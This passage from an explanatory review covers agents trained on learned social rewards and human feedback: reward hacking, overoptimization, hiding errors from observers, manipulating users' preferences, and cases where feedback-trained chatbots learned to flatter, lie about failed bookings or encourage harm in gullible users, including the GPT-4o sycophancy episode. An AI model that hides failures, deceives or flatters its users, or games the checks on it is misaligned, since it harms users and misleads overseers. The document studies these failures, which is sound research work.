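Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose their agent as a model of how children acquire values. What people enjoy varies too much between cultures to be innate (food that is painfully spicy in one place is bland in another), and they argue that differences in physical surroundings can't explain all of the variation either. Other people must therefore supply much of the reward. Yet children don't abandon what they have learned when a parent leaves the room, so they must have internalized some version of the parent's rewards. Internalized rewards would be useful to a creature that can't plan far enough ahead to work out why a custom is worth keeping.

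The paper links this to attachment theory, the theory of the bond between children and their caregivers, in which a child forms an "internal working model". The link is loose, because John Bowlby, who founded the theory, used the term mainly for what the child expects of the caregiver and of itself, such as whether she will come when it cries. A child could predict that perfectly without sharing any of her tastes. The paper's evidence also comes entirely from simulated grids, and a child's good habits could outlast supervision for other reasons. Other people may go on rewarding the habits, or the habits may bring their own benefits, as sharing toys does for the girl in Ho and colleagues' example.

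Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, instead proposes that people carry an innate reward function with them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns within a lifetime, including the cortex, and a part that doesn't, including the brainstem, which supplies innate drives and so plays the role of the reward function. *Social drives 1* (2025) traces both compassion and spite to a single circuit and splits that circuit's output into four streams of reward. One of them, which he calls approval reward, makes being liked or admired pleasant in itself. *Social drives 2* (2025) uses approval reward to explain behaviour ranging from enforcing norms to pursuing status.

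On this view, the wish for approval is innate, and a person learns what other people approve of. If merely thinking of a parent's approval is rewarding, the thought of being found out can still deter a child alone with a biscuit tin. The internal model in *Value Internalization* assigns reward to the outcome itself and doesn't represent the parent's opinion. If the parent telephoned to say that biscuits were fine today, a child who wants approval could change their behaviour at once, while an agent with an internal reward model would need new training data.

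In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader objects that approval reward can sustain a norm but can't start one, because somebody must first disapprove for another reason. Sympathy for the victims could be that reason if the behaviour does harm, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. The reply is that social patterns first arise from causes that aren't social, and then sustain themselves. That seems possible, but it leaves much of the explanation to the first step. The drive also depends on whose approval a person values. If a child didn't care what a parent thought, the parent's disapproval wouldn't keep the child out of the biscuit tin, whether the parent was there or not.

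In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes traces six common intuitions to approval reward, including that kindness and a willingness to accept correction come naturally, and that social norms mostly enforce themselves. People may therefore wrongly expect the same of an AI built without this drive. Byrnes adds that he isn't presenting approval reward as a great plan for building safe AI.

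These claims come without experiments, and the theory can be adapted somewhat to fit awkward cases. In the discussion of *6 reasons*, Byrnes says that sociopaths basically do have weak approval reward, along with weak sympathy. When asked why many of them still seek status, he attributes the wish for prestige mainly to approval reward and the wish for dominance mainly to a separate drive, which he says he mostly hasn't thought much about. A test would need to distinguish the two wishes without already assuming which drive is at work.

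## Why optimising a learned social reward can go wrong

The agent in *Value Internalization* that walked in loops went wrong because its model mispredicted the reward the caregiver would have given. There are three other ways a learned social reward can depart from what the observer endorses. Her reaction may not express her considered view. She may react to what she can see when something she can't see matters more. And her views may change, on their own or because of something the agent did.

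### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. J_proxy(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the proxy, and J_true(π) is what it earns under the reward the person actually wants the agent to maximise. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

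J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower with the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. Rewarding all three rooms equally is unhackable if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other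 two together.

The safe cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, for example, a robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom every day earns 2, and its work is worth 2 to the owner. A second robot rolls a die each morning, does nothing on a six, and otherwise cleans the whole house. It averages 2 × 5/6 ≈ 1.67 on the proxy and 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 for the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

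The general proof is similar to the die-rolling robot example. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions gives every level of reward in between, so any other policy matches one mixture under the proxy and one under the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, the proxy and the true reward rank the policy and any mixture between the two in opposite orders. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues show that this also holds among policies close to optimal. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

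A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since it counts even policies that score badly on the proxy but would be very good in fact, and the agent may never find these. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and instead considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one the agent already has. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. The looping agent meets this definition if the reference is the policy it had when its caregiver left.

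### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as an agent optimises a proxy. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model with it and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised the language model's answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model to see when the two rewards diverged.

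They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the trained policy gives. It is 0 for an unchanged policy, and it would be log 10, or about 2.3, if training had made each of those answers ten times as likely. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward after reinforcement learning followed

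R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constant α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly that benefit shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain there is β × d.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4. The gain falls to zero at d ≈ 7.39, and beyond that the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. In this example, lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d ≈ 4.48 and raises the peak gain to 1.79.

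Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring answers partly picks lucky noise, and the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

With equal variances, half of the improvement is real, so the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. The robot that watered cacti because it had learned from ferns made the same kind of mistake.

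Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted their results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

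Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't describe the relationship cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the largest KL divergence that the designer allows. Raising K helps until it reaches about log M. Beyond that point the data can't support any further gain, and the policy risks over-optimising. With 1,000 comparisons log M is 6.9, and doubling the data adds only 0.7. The full formula also multiplies M by the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which lowers the limit.

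Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. If the gain were proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues didn't test Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, because they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

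In both experiments, the labels came from a model whose scores were defined as the truth, so the curves measure only errors in predicting those scores. Gao and colleagues point out that over-optimisation also comes from the mismatch between people's labels and their actual intent, which their set-up leaves out.

### People smile when they are frustrated

In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) compared acted and real frustration. For the acted frustration, they asked 15 people to describe a frustrating experience and encouraged them to show it in their faces. People did not smile in 90% of these cases.

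Then the researchers gave 27 other people a web form to fill in. The form rejected the date for being in the wrong format and the "About Me" section for being shorter than 500 characters. Copying was disabled, so people couldn't paste their earlier answers back in. A message falsely claimed that 94.5% of previous participants had finished in under two minutes, and the form ended with a series of nearly unreadable CAPTCHAs that rejected every answer. In 90% of these cases people smiled, although they reported being significantly frustrated.

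Human judges did worse than chance at classifying the frustrated smiles. A program that tracked how each smile developed over time distinguished frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92% accuracy, so the faces did contain the information. But the program only had to distinguish frustration with the form from delight at a video of a laughing baby, and a robot at home would have to deal with many more states. A decoder trained on acted expressions would learn that frustrated people don't smile. It would then label many real frustrations as approval, which would give the reward the wrong sign. EMPATHIC's observers weren't acting either, and their smiles were weak evidence of their gains and losses.

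In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) similarly question the common assumption that a person's emotional state is easy to infer from facial movements. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and found that typical study designs miss the real-life variation in how people convey and interpret emotion. The summary quotes their conclusion that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl.

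Barrett estimated in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that angry people scowl roughly 25% of the time. A decoder that detects anger only from scowls would then miss most of it, and many of the scowls it detects could have other causes. Suppose the owner is angry on 10% of occasions and scowls on 5% of the others, perhaps because she is concentrating. She then scowls from anger on 2.5% of all occasions and for other reasons on 4.5%, so only about 36% of her scowls mean anger.

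Even professional actors vary in how they express an emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion, and they expressed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability. People who rated the photographs also changed their judgements when they knew the scenario, which is information that EMPATHIC's decoder doesn't receive.

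Facial expressions are still useful evidence of what people feel. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Better decoders may well infer feelings from faces more accurately, but they can't ensure that people endorse what makes them feel good. The owner's delight at a bowl of crisps late at night may be genuine even if the owner doesn't endorse eating them.

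### Rewarding what looks good

The monitored decision processes discussed earlier assume that an observer who sees an event gives the right reward for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an observer who gives a reward after seeing only part of what happened. She assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced what she saw, and judges by the average. An agent trained on these judgements learns to make its behaviour look good to her.

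For example, suppose the plant-watering robot has spilled water. The owner values a visible puddle at −1 and a puddle under the rug at −3, because it rots the floorboards. If the robot pulls the rug over the puddle, she sees only the rug. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a puddle underneath, her average judgement is −0.3, so the robot gets a better reaction than if it had left the puddle visible. This is true as long as she thinks the chance is below one in three.

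Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent gains approval by making the observer overestimate it more than she would under a truly best policy. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real value so that she won't underestimate it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, a robot might drag a fern into the living room to water it in front of its owner, breaking a few fronds on the way. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the observer sees is fully determined by what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that looks worse.

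They checked the theory on an agent that installs software while a simulated person reads the log. When the person was too trusting, the agent learned to suppress error messages, and it stopped doing so exactly at the point the theory predicted. When the person was too sceptical, the agent produced long logs that she would have preferred not to read. These are tiny examples with an artificial observer, but a similar failure has occurred with human feedback. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that, in an early preference-learning experiment, learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

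### Changing the observer

So far we have assumed that the observer's wishes are fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob gives the first conspiracy theory a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he gives every later one +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which the agent can permanently change a person. If the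 changed person would give a higher average reward than the agent could get without the change, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues group TAMER with systems that optimise reactions as they occur. The comparison is loose because TAMER doesn't add up later reactions, so it has no reason to accept Bob's initial −100, though it could still choose the clickbait.

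When a system learns a reward model once and then optimises it, changing the person no longer changes the reward, but other problems arise. If the system learns its model when Bob already believes conspiracy theories, it will keep showing them to him, and if he recovers, it will try to convert him back. Retraining may not help, because a person the system has kept in that state will ask for more of the same. A fixed reward can also make the system change the person as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimises his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates every day as a poet −10.

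These arguments rest on theory and toy examples, so they show that an incentive exists but not how often a real agent would discover it. There is stronger evidence that observers change on their own, including MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dogs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the flattery some language models learn from human ratings comes from an incentive to influence the raters.

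### How absence changes the risks

The model's predictions get worse when the observer leaves, because her frowns no longer correct it. The agent can keep optimising past the point where the true reward peaks on Gao and colleagues' curve, and nobody will notice because nobody is measuring the true reward.

While the owner is away, the robot collects no new misread smiles, but those already in the training data keep their influence, and she can no longer overrule them by sending back the crisps. Errors that arose because she saw only part of what the robot did also persist. If the robot learned while she was home that a rug over a puddle earns a better reaction than a puddle, its model may go on rewarding the rug in an empty house. The pressure to hide things could even increase if her reaction on her return counts as feedback on the whole week, because she would be judging days of behaviour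 from a single look at the living room.

A robot has less opportunity to influence the observer while she is away. It can't make her smile, and if it is trained on a fixed model of her reactions, it gains nothing by trying. Its actions can still affect her indirectly, for instance if she comes home to a kitchen stocked only with crisps. Meanwhile, her tastes and standards keep changing, so the model gradually becomes out of date.

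### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one. In principle this reduces the damage from all four gaps, because it limits how far the agent can exploit any error in the reward. It doesn't correct errors the old policy already makes, such as hiding puddles. Gao and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the reward that grew with the KL divergence between the two policies. At a given divergence, the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold reward, and it acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

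Early stopping helps only if the designer knows when to stop, and Gao and colleagues could tell when the reward had peaked only by using the gold model. Aouad and colleagues' rule is more useful for an agent whose observer is about to leave, because it sets the limit on optimisation from the amount of data, which the designer already knows. But they derived the rule for comparisons between answers, and nobody has established how much information a smile provides relative to a comparison.

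Mohammedalamen and Bowling's cautious robot used another remedy, an ensemble of separately trained reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite work on language models by Eisenstein and colleagues, reporting that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. An ensemble helps with mispredictions where the data leave room for the models to disagree. If every model has learned from the same rueful smiles or the same hidden puddles, they will all confidently make the same mistake.

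Fresh feedback should help more with misprediction. If the observer supplies new labels in k rounds, each covering an equal part of the distance d, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of

β × d × log k

With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the earlier gain of 1.36. This is probably too optimistic, because the prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the formula breaks down over short distances. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a reward function repaired with feedback can't produce a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

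When the observer is absent, the agent has to get fresh feedback through visits or messages. This feedback would also keep the model up to date as her standards change. But if her view is still incomplete, her new reactions will contain the same errors as the old ones, and every visit gives the agent another chance to influence her.

Lang and colleagues therefore tried to correct for the person's incomplete view by building what she could see and what she believed into the learning program. This produced the best policy in three of four toy cases where ordinary training had failed. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback was still compatible with several reward functions. The program was also given the simulated person's beliefs in advance, whereas a robot would have to estimate its owner's. They prove that small errors in estimating these beliefs do only limited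 harm when the feedback is enough to determine the reward.

Of these remedies, only asking for a considered judgement addresses the difference between a reaction and an endorsement. On Sunday the owner can say that she wants apples, however she reacts when the crisps arrive. But her judgement depends on what she knows, so she would need to know about the puddle under the rug. Carroll and colleagues also warn that if everything is judged in retrospect, nothing stops the agent from influencing the judge. For example, after a year of getting crisps every night, the owner may choose crisps even after careful thought.

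They compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system at all. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Watering the ferns would pass if no version of the owner would rather let them die.

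## 2019 to 2026: language models trained on users' reactions

A chatbot built on a language model gets reactions from far more people than any robot does. Users thank it, correct it, press a thumbs-up button or give up. Developers can record these reactions and keep training the chatbot after the users have left, either on the recordings or with a second model that predicts how users would react to a new answer.

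### A chatbot rewarded for laughter

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied a similar idea to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), a year after Jaques's study of sketches and smiles. Over several months, they let people chat with more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 user messages, each paired with the chatbot's response. They computed a reward from seven quantities.

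| Reward term | How the program computed it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word in the chatbot's message, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurred in the user's reply | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | Length of the user's reply | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | How positive the user's reply was | 0.142 |
| Change in sentiment | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
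| Similarity | How close the chatbot's message was in meaning to the user's | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later messages | 0.120 |

The sentiment score came from an existing program trained on tweets to predict which emojis go with a text. The researchers gave each emoji a value by hand, much as Broekens had done with a smile. The question reward doesn't depend on the user.

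The training program used Q-learning, with the conversation so far as the state and the next word as the action. The vocabulary had 20,000 words, and the program couldn't test new sentences on people, which makes the "highest Q in the next state" term unreliable. Suppose 1,000 possible next words are all worth 1, and the program's estimates are off by random amounts of up to 0.5. The highest estimate will then be close to 1.5. If the chatbot were talking to people, it would try that word and their reactions would correct the estimate, but training only on recordings leaves the error in place.

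Jaques and colleagues used two corrections. They computed each estimate of future value five times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and took the lowest. They also penalised the policy for moving away from the original chatbot, so that each word earned

reward / c + log p(word) − log π(word)

where p is the word's probability under the original chatbot, π is its probability under the new policy, and c was 2. If the program had only one word to choose, the best policy would multiply each original probability by e^(reward/2) and rescale. A word that earned 1 more than another would become about 1.65 times as likely relative to it, so a word that made no sense in the first place would stay rare.

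Ninety paid online workers talked to the resulting chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The three methods without the penalty averaged between 10.6 and 11.9, and the three with it between 14.0 and 14.7, a statistically significant difference. One of the chatbots without the penalty had learned to ask a question in every message and make each message as long as possible, which earned the reward but produced gibberish. The chatbots with the penalty became polite and cheerful.

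The retrained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people than the original did, but people didn't rate them any higher for quality. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to rewards that leave out much of what makes a good conversation. They also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The one trained on users' sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.4, while the one trained on laughter and the one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes each scored 13.0. The margins of error were plus or minus about 1.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain. People rarely used the vote buttons, although the researchers had told them to.

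### Models that predict the button

Jaques and colleagues trained on recorded reactions without a separate social reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses one, which predicts whether users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. The paper reports that over ten past updates to a language model, the predicted rate of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate among live users. With only ten updates, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. The researchers call Love reactions a solid proxy for satisfaction because they also correlate with users staying longer. But they warn that their model mainly captures positive tone, and they use it alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

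Other signals are harder to turn into labels. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on clicks, copies and skips. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or simply had no reason to copy it. Earlier researchers who collected feedback through key presses had the same difficulty interpreting a trainer's silence. Users also copy some kinds of answer more than others, whatever their quality. The method sorts the training examples into four hidden groups to correct for both the ambiguity and the uneven copying, and the researchers report better reward models.

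The reward model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) is a reaction decoder because it needs users' implicit feedback as input. Developers therefore have to show new answers to users in every round of training.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model is trained on user feedback and some users give a thumbs-up to answers that harm them. They used a second language model to simulate the users, because testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

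In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the program labelled especially well-received conversations thumbs-up and especially badly received ones thumbs-down. A method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) then made responses like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and responses like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. KTO suits this data because it doesn't need two answers to the same question. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated the rounds until the reward stopped rising.

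| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| The user confides a wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Hearing that all is well | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
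| The user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

At the start, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well, except in some cases where users were unsure. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. The false booking confirmation works like the rug over the puddle, because the user rates what she can see.

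Williams and colleagues tested whether sensible feedback from most users would outweigh a few badly judged thumbs-ups. They made only some of the users in the first situation "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why a small share is enough. Suppose that 98 of 100 users reward sound advice with +1 and punish encouragement with −1, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everybody sound advice earns an average reward of 0.96, and giving everybody encouragement earns −0.96. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can earn 1 by giving each group what it likes. The majority then has no influence on how the chatbot treats the other two users, and a developer who watches the average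 sees it rise by only 0.04.

In the experiment, the chatbot could identify gameable users from background information that described them as gullible or overdependent on it. The result also held when the description didn't call them gullible.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

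They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they entered the training data. They tried versions with a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every situation. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The veto model often failed to recognise that as harmful. In the first and last situations, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

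Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and none at all when only 2% of the users were gameable. When the researchers asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable account of how it reached an answer.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would do so with real people. Williams and colleagues picked situations where they expected trouble, and they concede that the one with the undecided user is unrealistic. The 2% result is their best defence because it requires only that a few real users reward bad answers. They add that paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

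### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The rollback to the previous version began the next day and took about 24 hours.

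OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and that this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers the new signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

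Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.74. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. Only the weighting has changed, and each signal may be reasonable by itself.

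OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, but it publishes no measurement of their separate effects. The episode is therefore good evidence that a large developer's tests can miss the problem, but weaker evidence about how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

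OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those required before release measured flattery, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The general evaluations looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the training had just rewarded. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update. It now describes that decision as wrong.

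The company said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should bring the reward closer to what users endorse, though people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that flatters them.

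### Learning from the next message

A developer can learn more from a user's message asking for labels on a graph than from a thumbs-down, because the message identifies what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to use such messages. They used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

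| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Users rarely give praise, so a program that learned only from praise would ignore nearly everything they write. After the fifth turn of a conversation, users tried again and gave feedback in 83% of their messages.

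The first of Jin and colleagues' two methods has the model rewrite an answer in the light of the user's complaint. The rewrite, y⁺, and the original, y⁻, form a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model's score rises when it makes the rewrite more likely, and the original less likely, than the frozen copy does.

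The second method also works for requests that nobody followed up. It summarises a user's past conversations in a persona, which might note that the user likes statistics. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the model is trained to prefer the best answer to the worst. This is close to a robot working from a social reward model, since no user reacts to the 64 answers. But the reward model was an existing one that predicts general preferences, so its only information about the individual user is the persona.

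In a test on held-out conversations, another language model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 32.5% of these comparisons before it was trained on rewrites. After training, it won 54.9% when it also received the user's persona. Ten people compared 50 answers each and preferred the trained models to the original Llama model 73% to 74% of the time.

Much of this gain didn't come from the feedback. The same training raised the win rate to 47.3%, about two-thirds of the full gain, when the model rewrote its answers without seeing the original answer or the complaint. Personas added about four points to the second method, but almost nothing on standard tests that involve no particular user. Jin and colleagues also tested reasoning, where average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users who pointed out errors in that experiment were simulated.

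The data also needed heavy filtering. Training on rewrites improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with filtering, but only 2.5 points without it. The filter removed rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, because some users give feedback that is harmful or contradicts their earlier requests.

### Are follow-up messages too noisy?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found the same problem with praise. They examined WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, where people mainly try out and compare chatbots. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In some of the conversations they read, users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Reinforcing praised answers would teach a model to answer more requests of this kind.

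They then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to thousands of requests that had led to a complaint, from either the request alone or the request and the complaint, and trained two smaller models on the answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on answers written with the complaint gave higher scores in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed tasks, it gave lower scores in all four, and the largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8.

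Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow clear instructions less closely. A follow-up message often adds a wish that the first request didn't contain. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then explain that it should be vegan. A model trained on that exchange could wrongly learn to make every pasta recipe vegan.

That example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, in which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that feedback is too noisy. They kept only the 48% of feedback that should apply to anybody with the same question. They made a second set of examples by planting errors in good answers, such as swapping a cause and its effect, and generating feedback about the errors. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the answers.

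| Test | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

A language model judge often failed to detect the improvement. In real conversations where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also declare a tie, so the remaining verdicts weren't all votes for the worse answer. If studies such as Liu and colleagues' rely on judges like this, they may underestimate how much feedback helps.

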